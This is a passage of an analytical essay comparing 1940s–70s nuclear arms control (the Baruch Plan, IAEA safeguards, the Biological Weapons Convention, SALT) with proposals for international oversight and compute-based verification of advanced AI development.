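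Detailed planning began only after the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb to the public. In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

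The State Department now needed a plan to take to the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, chairman of a large public power agency, led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist. The others were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They worked almost continuously for seven weeks to finish *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

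The consultants started by looking for a good inspection system. Most people who had thought about the problem wanted a treaty that banned bombs and sent inspectors to make sure nobody built them. The consultants unanimously rejected this approach because making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve much of the same work. Inspectors would find lawful factories and have to work out what the owners meant to do with the product.

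They also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch the workers as well as the instruments. The agency would have to keep track of scientists too, probably including students. To recognise a new kind of factory, inspectors would need to know as much as the people who ran it, but few talented scientists would choose a career of auditing other people's work. Foreigners prying into mines and laboratories would cause constant quarrels, and each country's suspicion that the others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat.

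The consultants concluded that governments should not do any of the dangerous work. This was conceivable because nobody knew how to start a chain reaction without uranium. Under their plan, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would study atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess the mine's purpose. The Authority would also do research and develop nuclear power. Barnard and colleagues expected this to attract good scientists, who would notice evasions during their ordinary work.

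Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, operate small research reactors and generate some electricity with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants believed that engineers could "denature" this fuel by adding material that would make it unsuitable for bombs and be very difficult to remove.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the host country's army, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries. If a state seized the plants on its soil, everyone would see that it was preparing for war, and other countries would have similar plants of their own. A state that took the fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs, which would give the other members time to respond.

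Two technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. Denaturing never worked as the consultants hoped, and critics, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said so soon after the plan became public. Geologists also found much more uranium than expected, which made international ownership of the mines unworkable by the 1950s, according to the Los Alamos laboratory article *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026).

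The consultants proposed that the United States give up its information, plants and bombs in stages, but they did not say when it should stop making bombs, the most sensitive political question. Even the early stages carried some risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

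President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote it. He wanted swift punishment for any state that broke the rules, possibly including atomic attack. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but Baruch wanted to remove this veto in atomic matters. He also wanted to leave mining to private companies and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. He presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a different plan.

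| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Authority surveys and takes over raw materials | Survey of resources, including Soviet ones | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | US gives them up at a late stage, with no date | US gives them up once controls work | US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Uranium mines | Authority runs them | Private companies run them under supervision | No international ownership |
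| Response to violations | Other states decide | Swift punishment without a veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium while the United States went on making bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the United States was also rapidly withdrawing troops from Europe and relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army.

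Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the Soviet complaint about the order of the steps was fair. He wrote that Moscow had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. Wallace also considered the dispute over the veto pointless, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could take any action they liked, including war, whatever happened in the Security Council.

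### From the autumn of 1946 to the Soviet bomb

Cables from Stalin's files show that the Soviet position shifted slightly in the six months after Baruch's speech, although *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, reports that neither side budged. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The proposal was still far from what the Americans wanted, because the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

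On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote had no practical effect. Diplomats kept negotiating until 1949 without reaching an agreement. On 29 August that year, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officials.

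### Could a better plan have succeeded?

The order of the steps gave Moscow a good reason to refuse. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* objected that the United States would keep making bombs while other countries submitted to controls. But a fairer order could only have worked if Stalin had been willing to stop his own programme, and he had launched a crash effort to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was speaking with hindsight, but the date of the crash programme supports his view. The cables cannot show how Stalin would have responded to a better offer, because he never received one.

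Secrecy made American officials less willing to offer a deal. Groves usually told them that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could challenge him. In September 1944, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries might catch up within four years, an estimate that proved far more accurate. Military planners were also badly informed. One plan from January 1946 assumed that the air force could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Officials who believed the country had a large arsenal and a twenty-year lead had little reason to give up either.

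Domestic politics made a compromise even harder. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing anything. Truman picked Baruch to reassure Congress, and soon regretted the choice. Scientists who might have improved the international plan spent much of that year lobbying for civilian control of atomic energy at home.

There is also good reason to doubt that either government was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviets wanted propaganda too, and hoped to learn about the American programme. According to *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* (1946), the US ambassador asked to meet Stalin in November and said that Truman was interested in atomic control. An ambassador would probably have said this whether or not it was true. The consultants, by contrast, seem to have believed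 in their plan. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer later dismissed Baruch's version as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better-informed officials could have saved the plan, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. They can imagine success only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong.

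This complicates the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues draw, that a rival will reject a plan that freezes the other side's lead. The Soviets did make this complaint in public, as when Molotov told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. But a complaint can be justified without being the real reason for a refusal, and Stalin would probably have built the bomb under a fairer plan too. The record better supports a more modest lesson, that an unfair plan gives a government that means to refuse a respectable excuse and makes it hard to know whether that government would have accepted a fair one.

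### Zaidi and Dafoe's advice and their cautions

Zaidi and Dafoe are struck that international ownership of atomic energy, which would have sounded absurd in 1944, was official American policy two years later. The bomb had frightened people, and the war had discredited ordinary diplomacy. Even officials who thought mainly in terms of national power supported the proposal for a while, some to please the public and others because they expected to blame Moscow when the talks failed. Their support was often decisive but brief, so Zaidi and Dafoe advise reformers to build broad coalitions and expect defections. They also suggest approaching officials who are about to leave office. Stimson made his strongest appeal for international control just before he retired, when he had little to lose.

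Besides the problem of having only one case, Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. They also list many differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments owned nuclear technology in the 1940s, and its economic value was uncertain, whereas private companies lead in AI and much of the economy already uses it. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore put less weight on the plan's failure than on how officials formed their beliefs and changed their minds. Their warning about Groves fits this approach because it concerns what happens when one person controls the evidence.

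### A single authority for advanced AI

Some people have proposed an AI monopoly much like the Atomic Development Authority. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis outlined a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's). The consortium alone would develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would forbid everyone else to try, though companies could still make AI for narrow purposes. The three did not address whether governments would agree to this. Others want a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, which would pool money and computers for research without shutting down research elsewhere. No country would have to give up a lead to join, so the Baruch Plan is little guide to its chances.

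The consultants' best argument applies in part to a monopoly on training large AI models. If only one body may train models above a certain size, any other training run of that size is a violation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors could find the big data centres, but companies can train new models on the same chips they use to serve customers, and inspectors could not tell the difference from outside the building. An authority would have to own the large data centres or supervise them constantly. In 1946 there was no commercial nuclear power industry, so the authority the consultants proposed would have had far less private business to take over.

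The line between safe and dangerous work would also move quickly. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to match a given model, so the authority would have to keep lowering its limit and taking over smaller data centres.

The consultants' plan for surviving a seizure would work poorly for AI. A state that seized an enrichment plant would still have to produce the material and build the bombs, while a state that seized a data centre might have a finished model running the same day. It might not need to seize anything, because an employee could copy the model's weights and the other members might never find out. Placing data centres in several countries would keep any one member from being left without a model, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

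A monopoly also needs a policy towards states that refuse to join. During the American atomic monopoly, some generals favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and even Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, argued for threatening one. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to war weariness and partly to military weakness. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners could not locate many of their targets. Large data centres are much easier to find, so governments might be more tempted to attack them.

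In early 1946, one government owned every atomic bomb. Today a few American companies have the most capable AI models, and the US government can restrict these companies but does not own what they make. The lead also appears to be much shorter. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs. A smaller gap could make a fair exchange easier, if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that equal strength would have helped in 1946. But it leaves little time for diplomacy. The UN commission took more than six months after Baruch's speech to hold a vote, which did not settle the issue.

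Nothing in AI, including the Hugging Face breach, has yet had the effect of Hiroshima, though Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, asks whether AI has reached its own September 1945. Even after Hiroshima, ten months passed before Baruch presented his plan, and by then support in Washington was already fading. Bohr had appealed for international control in 1944, but no official had turned his appeal into a detailed plan by the time the bomb fell. Advocates of an AI authority who want to use the next shock would need a workable draft before it happens.

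### The Soviet objection returns

The *Global Times* attack on Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 closely resembles what Molotov said about Baruch. The charge is weak against the slowdown alone, because China would catch up if American companies were the only ones to slow down. It is stronger against Amodei's wider programme, which would deny China advanced chips and have the democracies agree on their own rules before approaching China. A Chinese official could reasonably ask, as Wallace did on Moscow's behalf, what the other side would give up and when.

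American critics make a domestic version of this complaint when they say safety rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from new competitors. Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants to win the AI race. His position is closer to that of Groves, who told Congress in January 1946 that if atomic weapons were to exist, America must have "the best, the biggest and the most".

Negotiators could resolve the question of order by having both sides take each step at the same time. The United States and China could, for example, each open a few large data centres to inspectors on the same day and accept the same limit on training before either opened any more. Baruch offered the Soviets no such exchange, so the failure of his plan is not evidence against trying one.

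## Treaties with inspectors and treaties without

The consultants who drafted the American plan of 1946 thought that inspectors alone could never police atomic plants owned by governments. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments relied on inspectors anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now checks nuclear material in most countries, and Sam Altman and others want a similar body for AI. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for more than fifteen years.

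### Atoms for Peace and the treaty's bargain

In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that nuclear states give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. Governments agreed on the agency's statute in 1956, and the IAEA opened the following year. Its uranium bank remained minor because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. The agency still both promotes and polices nuclear technology. Congress ended that combination in the United States when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. In the IAEA's early years, states often accepted its inspectors as a condition of buying a reactor.

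The Cuban missile crisis persuaded governments to try something stronger, according to a former negotiator quoted in Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and did not have to accept inspections, but they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

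Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would send industrial spies as inspectors, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

### How safeguards work

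Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state reports every facility that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines, mills and some waste sites. Operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves. Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon, and they make some visits at random times. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

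Inspectors can't test everything precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose a state has secretly removed some material from ten of the 100 containers in a store. If inspectors test 20 containers at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. Testing 25 raises the chance to about 95 per cent. Baker writes that the IAEA aims for a detection rate between 90 and 95 per cent for the most sensitive material. But if the state had emptied just one container, a sample of 20 would include it only one time in five. Inspectors therefore also make quick, rough measurements of many containers, which are enough to reveal an empty one.

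Accounting is much harder in a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Some plutonium sticks to the pipes or ends up in waste. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At that volume, a typical measurement error of 1 per cent would leave the yearly accounts uncertain by about 80 kilograms.

Inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they must set the threshold at about 1.65 times the uncertainty, or 132 kilograms. A state that took exactly 132 kilograms would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.65 times the uncertainty:

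(1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

The IAEA estimates that a state needs 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb and calls this a "significant quantity", so 264 kilograms is 33 significant quantities. Some critics say a bomb could need much less. The loss of one significant quantity would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing. The plant would have to measure its plutonium to within 0.03 per cent to detect such a loss reliably.

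The problem has also occurred in practice. In 2003 Japanese officials reported that a smaller plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than expected from its records. They later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms, and nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen.

Inspectors therefore also watch the routes plutonium could take out of the building. They check the building against its floor plans to find every exit, and they install cameras. They also seal containers so that they can tell whether anyone has opened them. If a seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. Surprise visits make it harder to prepare a cover-up. These methods can show that someone moved material, but often not how much.

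### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Comprehensive safeguards covered only the places a state had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

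In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country and wipe surfaces to collect particles of uranium or plutonium. A state may say it cannot admit them to a particular place, but it must try to satisfy them in some other way.

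The protocol is voluntary. By 2023 over half of the treaty's non-nuclear members had adopted it. In the many that had not, the IAEA does not claim that there are no secret facilities. The agency also has no reliable way to find such facilities itself, so it depends mainly on investigating tips from national intelligence services.

Baker finds no known major failure in countries that have both agreements. That is encouraging, but some violations may remain secret, and governments that plan to cheat have good reason not to adopt the protocol. The IAEA also cannot punish violations itself. It reports suspected ones to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a penalty.

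### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2026

Almost every state belongs to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members meet every few years to review it. In May 2026 diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on an eight-page closing document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had also removed all mention of North Korea's weapons.

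The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each failure on a single regional dispute and thinks the conferences should not focus on such disputes. The treaty binds its members whether or not they agree on a closing document, so these failures do limited direct damage.

The loss of inspections in Iran is more serious. Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Before the attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the agency defines as a significant quantity. Nobody outside Iran knows where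 the uranium is. The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, and in September its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

Safeguards depend on an unbroken record, and inspectors will find it very hard to reconstruct one after 18 months. The bombing may also make other governments hesitate to declare sensitive sites, since Iran had let inspectors into the sites that were later attacked.

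### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. President Richard Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up little more by making a promise that nobody could check.

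The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing it, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on turning anthrax, plague and other diseases into weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain. After President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, American and Russian scientists mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

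Inspectors might not have prevented this. Soviet leaders refused foreign inspections of their military sites throughout the 1970s, so the country that most needed inspecting would probably not have joined a convention that required inspections. Inspectors would also have had little to count, because a few bacteria can multiply into tonnes in a fermenter, and a vaccine factory can use the same fermenters as a weapons plant.

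From 1995 diplomats negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft of about 200 pages. American officials argued that the visits would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has a permanent staff of only a few people. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might find suspicious patterns in trade records or satellite images, but it wouldn't give inspectors the right to enter laboratories.

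### When dual-use technology allows arms control

Nuclear technology and biotechnology are both dual-use, so dual use alone cannot explain why only nuclear technology has inspectors. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered a fuller explanation, arguing that an arms agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating without exposing a country's other secrets.

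They think two features of a technology determine how hard this is. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how much else the inspectors might learn. An inspector at a nuclear plant finds out little about a country's tanks or its banking system, but one at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products.

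Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform in the modern era. They found 24 and rated each as high or low on both features. Some ratings changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 cases: early satellites, long-range missiles from 1970. Agreements in both | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
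| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements in three | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970. Only the Biological Weapons Convention |

Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, where American satellites could recognise them, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. With satellites, civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle,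 and three rounds of talks failed.

These comparisons are more persuasive than the table as a whole, because they involve the same two countries within a few years. But relations between the superpowers also changed in those years, and the two authors made the ratings themselves. Some of the groups are also very small. Still, their explanation fits the American objections of 2001 well, because biotechnology was both hard to verify and full of commercial secrets.

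Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be like cyber weapons and drones, for which agreements almost always fail. An inspector might have to read a program's code to tell whether it was military, and banks, hospitals and armies all use the same methods. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI, but acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done.

Their rating fits finished AI software better than it fits the training of frontier models. If a rule covered every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not need to tell military runs from civilian ones. Training would then be closer to early satellites than to cyber weapons on the first scale. It would still do badly on the second scale, because a large data centre may hold a company's most valuable secrets, its customers' data and perhaps a government's intelligence work.

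### What an IAEA for AI would count

A few days after Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, he and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect any AI project above a certain size or capability. They left the details open. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out many of those details. It is a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed.

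The proposed system would measure the computing done on AI chips, because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find easily. It would cover computing that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for several months. Companies that own or rent that many chips would declare where the chips are and what ran on them, including the model's weights, training data and code. Governments could then attach different rules to the same system. For example, they could ban the wide release of any model that had not passed a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons.

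Inspectors would have to establish four things:

1. The company trained or ran the models it declared.
2. Those models obey the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
4. There are no large undeclared data centres.

A cheater needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks. To test the first, inspectors could repeat a random part of the declared training on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. To test the third, they could use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did and compare the total with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues would add security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. The methods that rely on people could start soon because they need little new technology, but the technical methods would be open to evasion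 until engineers solve several hard problems.

Inspectors of data centres would face an accounting problem similar to the one with plutonium. If they could measure the yearly work of a data centre with 100,000 chips to within 1 per cent, the same calculation implies that they would reliably detect a hidden job only if it used at least 3.3 per cent of the total. That is the work of 3,300 chips for a year, or about 13,400 chips for 90 days. Matching Grok-3 took roughly 150,000 chips for 90 days in the earlier example, so the hidden job would have less than a tenth of the computing it needed. But if better methods keep cutting that need by two-thirds a year, the computing that could be hidden would be enough within three years, provided that the developer could combine it into one training run.

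Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They want society to use the time gained to prepare defences, as Sastry and colleagues do in the case of chip controls.

### Who would be inspected, and what inspectors would miss

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers are exempt. An IAEA for AI would have to inspect the United States and China first, because their companies train most of the leading models. A better precedent is the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out on each other from the late 1980s, without the IAEA. Each government opened its own military sites to the other's inspectors. For AI, a government would also have to give inspectors access to private companies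 that compete with foreign rivals.

Counting chips would miss dangerous activities that need few of them. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it on 16 chips, far below any threshold that Baker and colleagues consider. Inspectors who only counted chips would probably have found nothing wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach in July, since the company was using its own computers for a test. A rule on how developers must isolate such tests might have helped, but inspectors would need another way to check compliance.

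Someone also has to write rules worth verifying. An inspector might confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test of hacking ability, but the test could be a poor measure of what the model can do. Baker and colleagues leave the problem of writing good rules to others.

### Is verification feasible?

Baker argued in 2023 that, if governments prepared, the difficulties of AI verification would be ones they had already overcome in nuclear arms control. States might fear revealing where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. He estimated that AI inspections need not cost more than nuclear ones, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. AI inspection has no precedent, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. He recommended developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting with a limited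 inspection system that governments could strengthen later.

He shows that at least one nuclear agreement coped with each difficulty, but his argument has a gap because no single agreement coped with all of them. The IAEA deals with commercial secrets but does not have to police the superpowers' weapons, and the superpowers inspected each other's missiles without having to enter hundreds of private businesses. An AI agreement would face all these problems at once. The bombing of Iran's inspected sites has also made his point about locations less reassuring than it was in 2023.

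The sceptics whose work Hatz reviews say that AI is hard to detect, that governments disagree about its dangers, and that it changes too fast. The first objection is truer of copied weights than of the largest training runs. Governments could quickly come to agree about the dangers, as they did about those of nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis, but nobody can plan on such a scare. The objection about speed is the hardest to answer. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the Additional Protocol, and almost thirty years later many states still have not adopted it.

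Confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have, might address Vaynman and Volpe's worry about secrets. It can let an inspector run a test on a model and see only whether the model passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But a pilot with a willing company is weak evidence that the method would work with a hostile government, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

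Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the best tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. Inspections would make cheating easier to detect but would also expose more secrets, which was the American objection to the biological protocol in 2001. Governments would probably accept them only if they were already very frightened of AI. With better tools, governments would not need to be so frightened before they agreed, but those tools need years of development and testing. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies were still asking the US government to help build them.

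## Rival powers: hotlines, arms limits and deterrence

Governments that cannot yet inspect each other's data centres can still try to avoid a war over AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position in 1962. Each had nuclear weapons that could reach the other, neither admitted the other's inspectors, and their leaders had no quick way to talk. Over the next ten years they set up a hotline, stopped testing bombs in the open air and limited their missiles.

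### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave both sides time to negotiate. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

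Neither leader fully controlled his forces or knew what the other side had. American officials were unaware that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. On 27 October, a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. That same day, a Soviet submarine captain came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. He had lost contact with Moscow, so nothing Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other could have stopped him. By one account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Historians still argue about how close the captain came to firing.

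### The hotline and the test ban

American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters, because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a telephone call through interpreters. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship. The Soviets could see American aircraft flying towards the area and might have thought they were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to the ship.

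The test ban followed in August 1963. The crisis had frightened both governments, and radioactive fallout from tests alarmed the public. But negotiations had stalled over inspections to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered two or three. The two sides resolved the dispute by exempting underground tests and banning the rest, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did little to slow the arms race, since the superpowers went on testing underground.

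### What satellites could count

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit the missiles themselves until 1972. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer leave it far behind. American satellites could also count Soviet missile silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors.

That May, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. The Americans accepted the smaller number partly because they had more bombers and better warheads. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic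 Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles.

Satellite images showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was fitting 550 of its missiles with three warheads each, which raised their total from 550 warheads to 1,650 without breaking the freeze on launchers. The Soviets soon put multiple warheads on their missiles too. An AI agreement that counted only data centres would have a similar weakness, because developers could keep improving their methods.

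| Agreement | Main term | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Direct written link | Nothing to check | Still in place, after upgrades |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests only underground | Detectors outside the other's territory | In force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two defensive sites each, later one | Satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT freeze, 1972 | No new missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
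| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of medium range | Inspections and satellites | Ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each | Inspections and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Inspections and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

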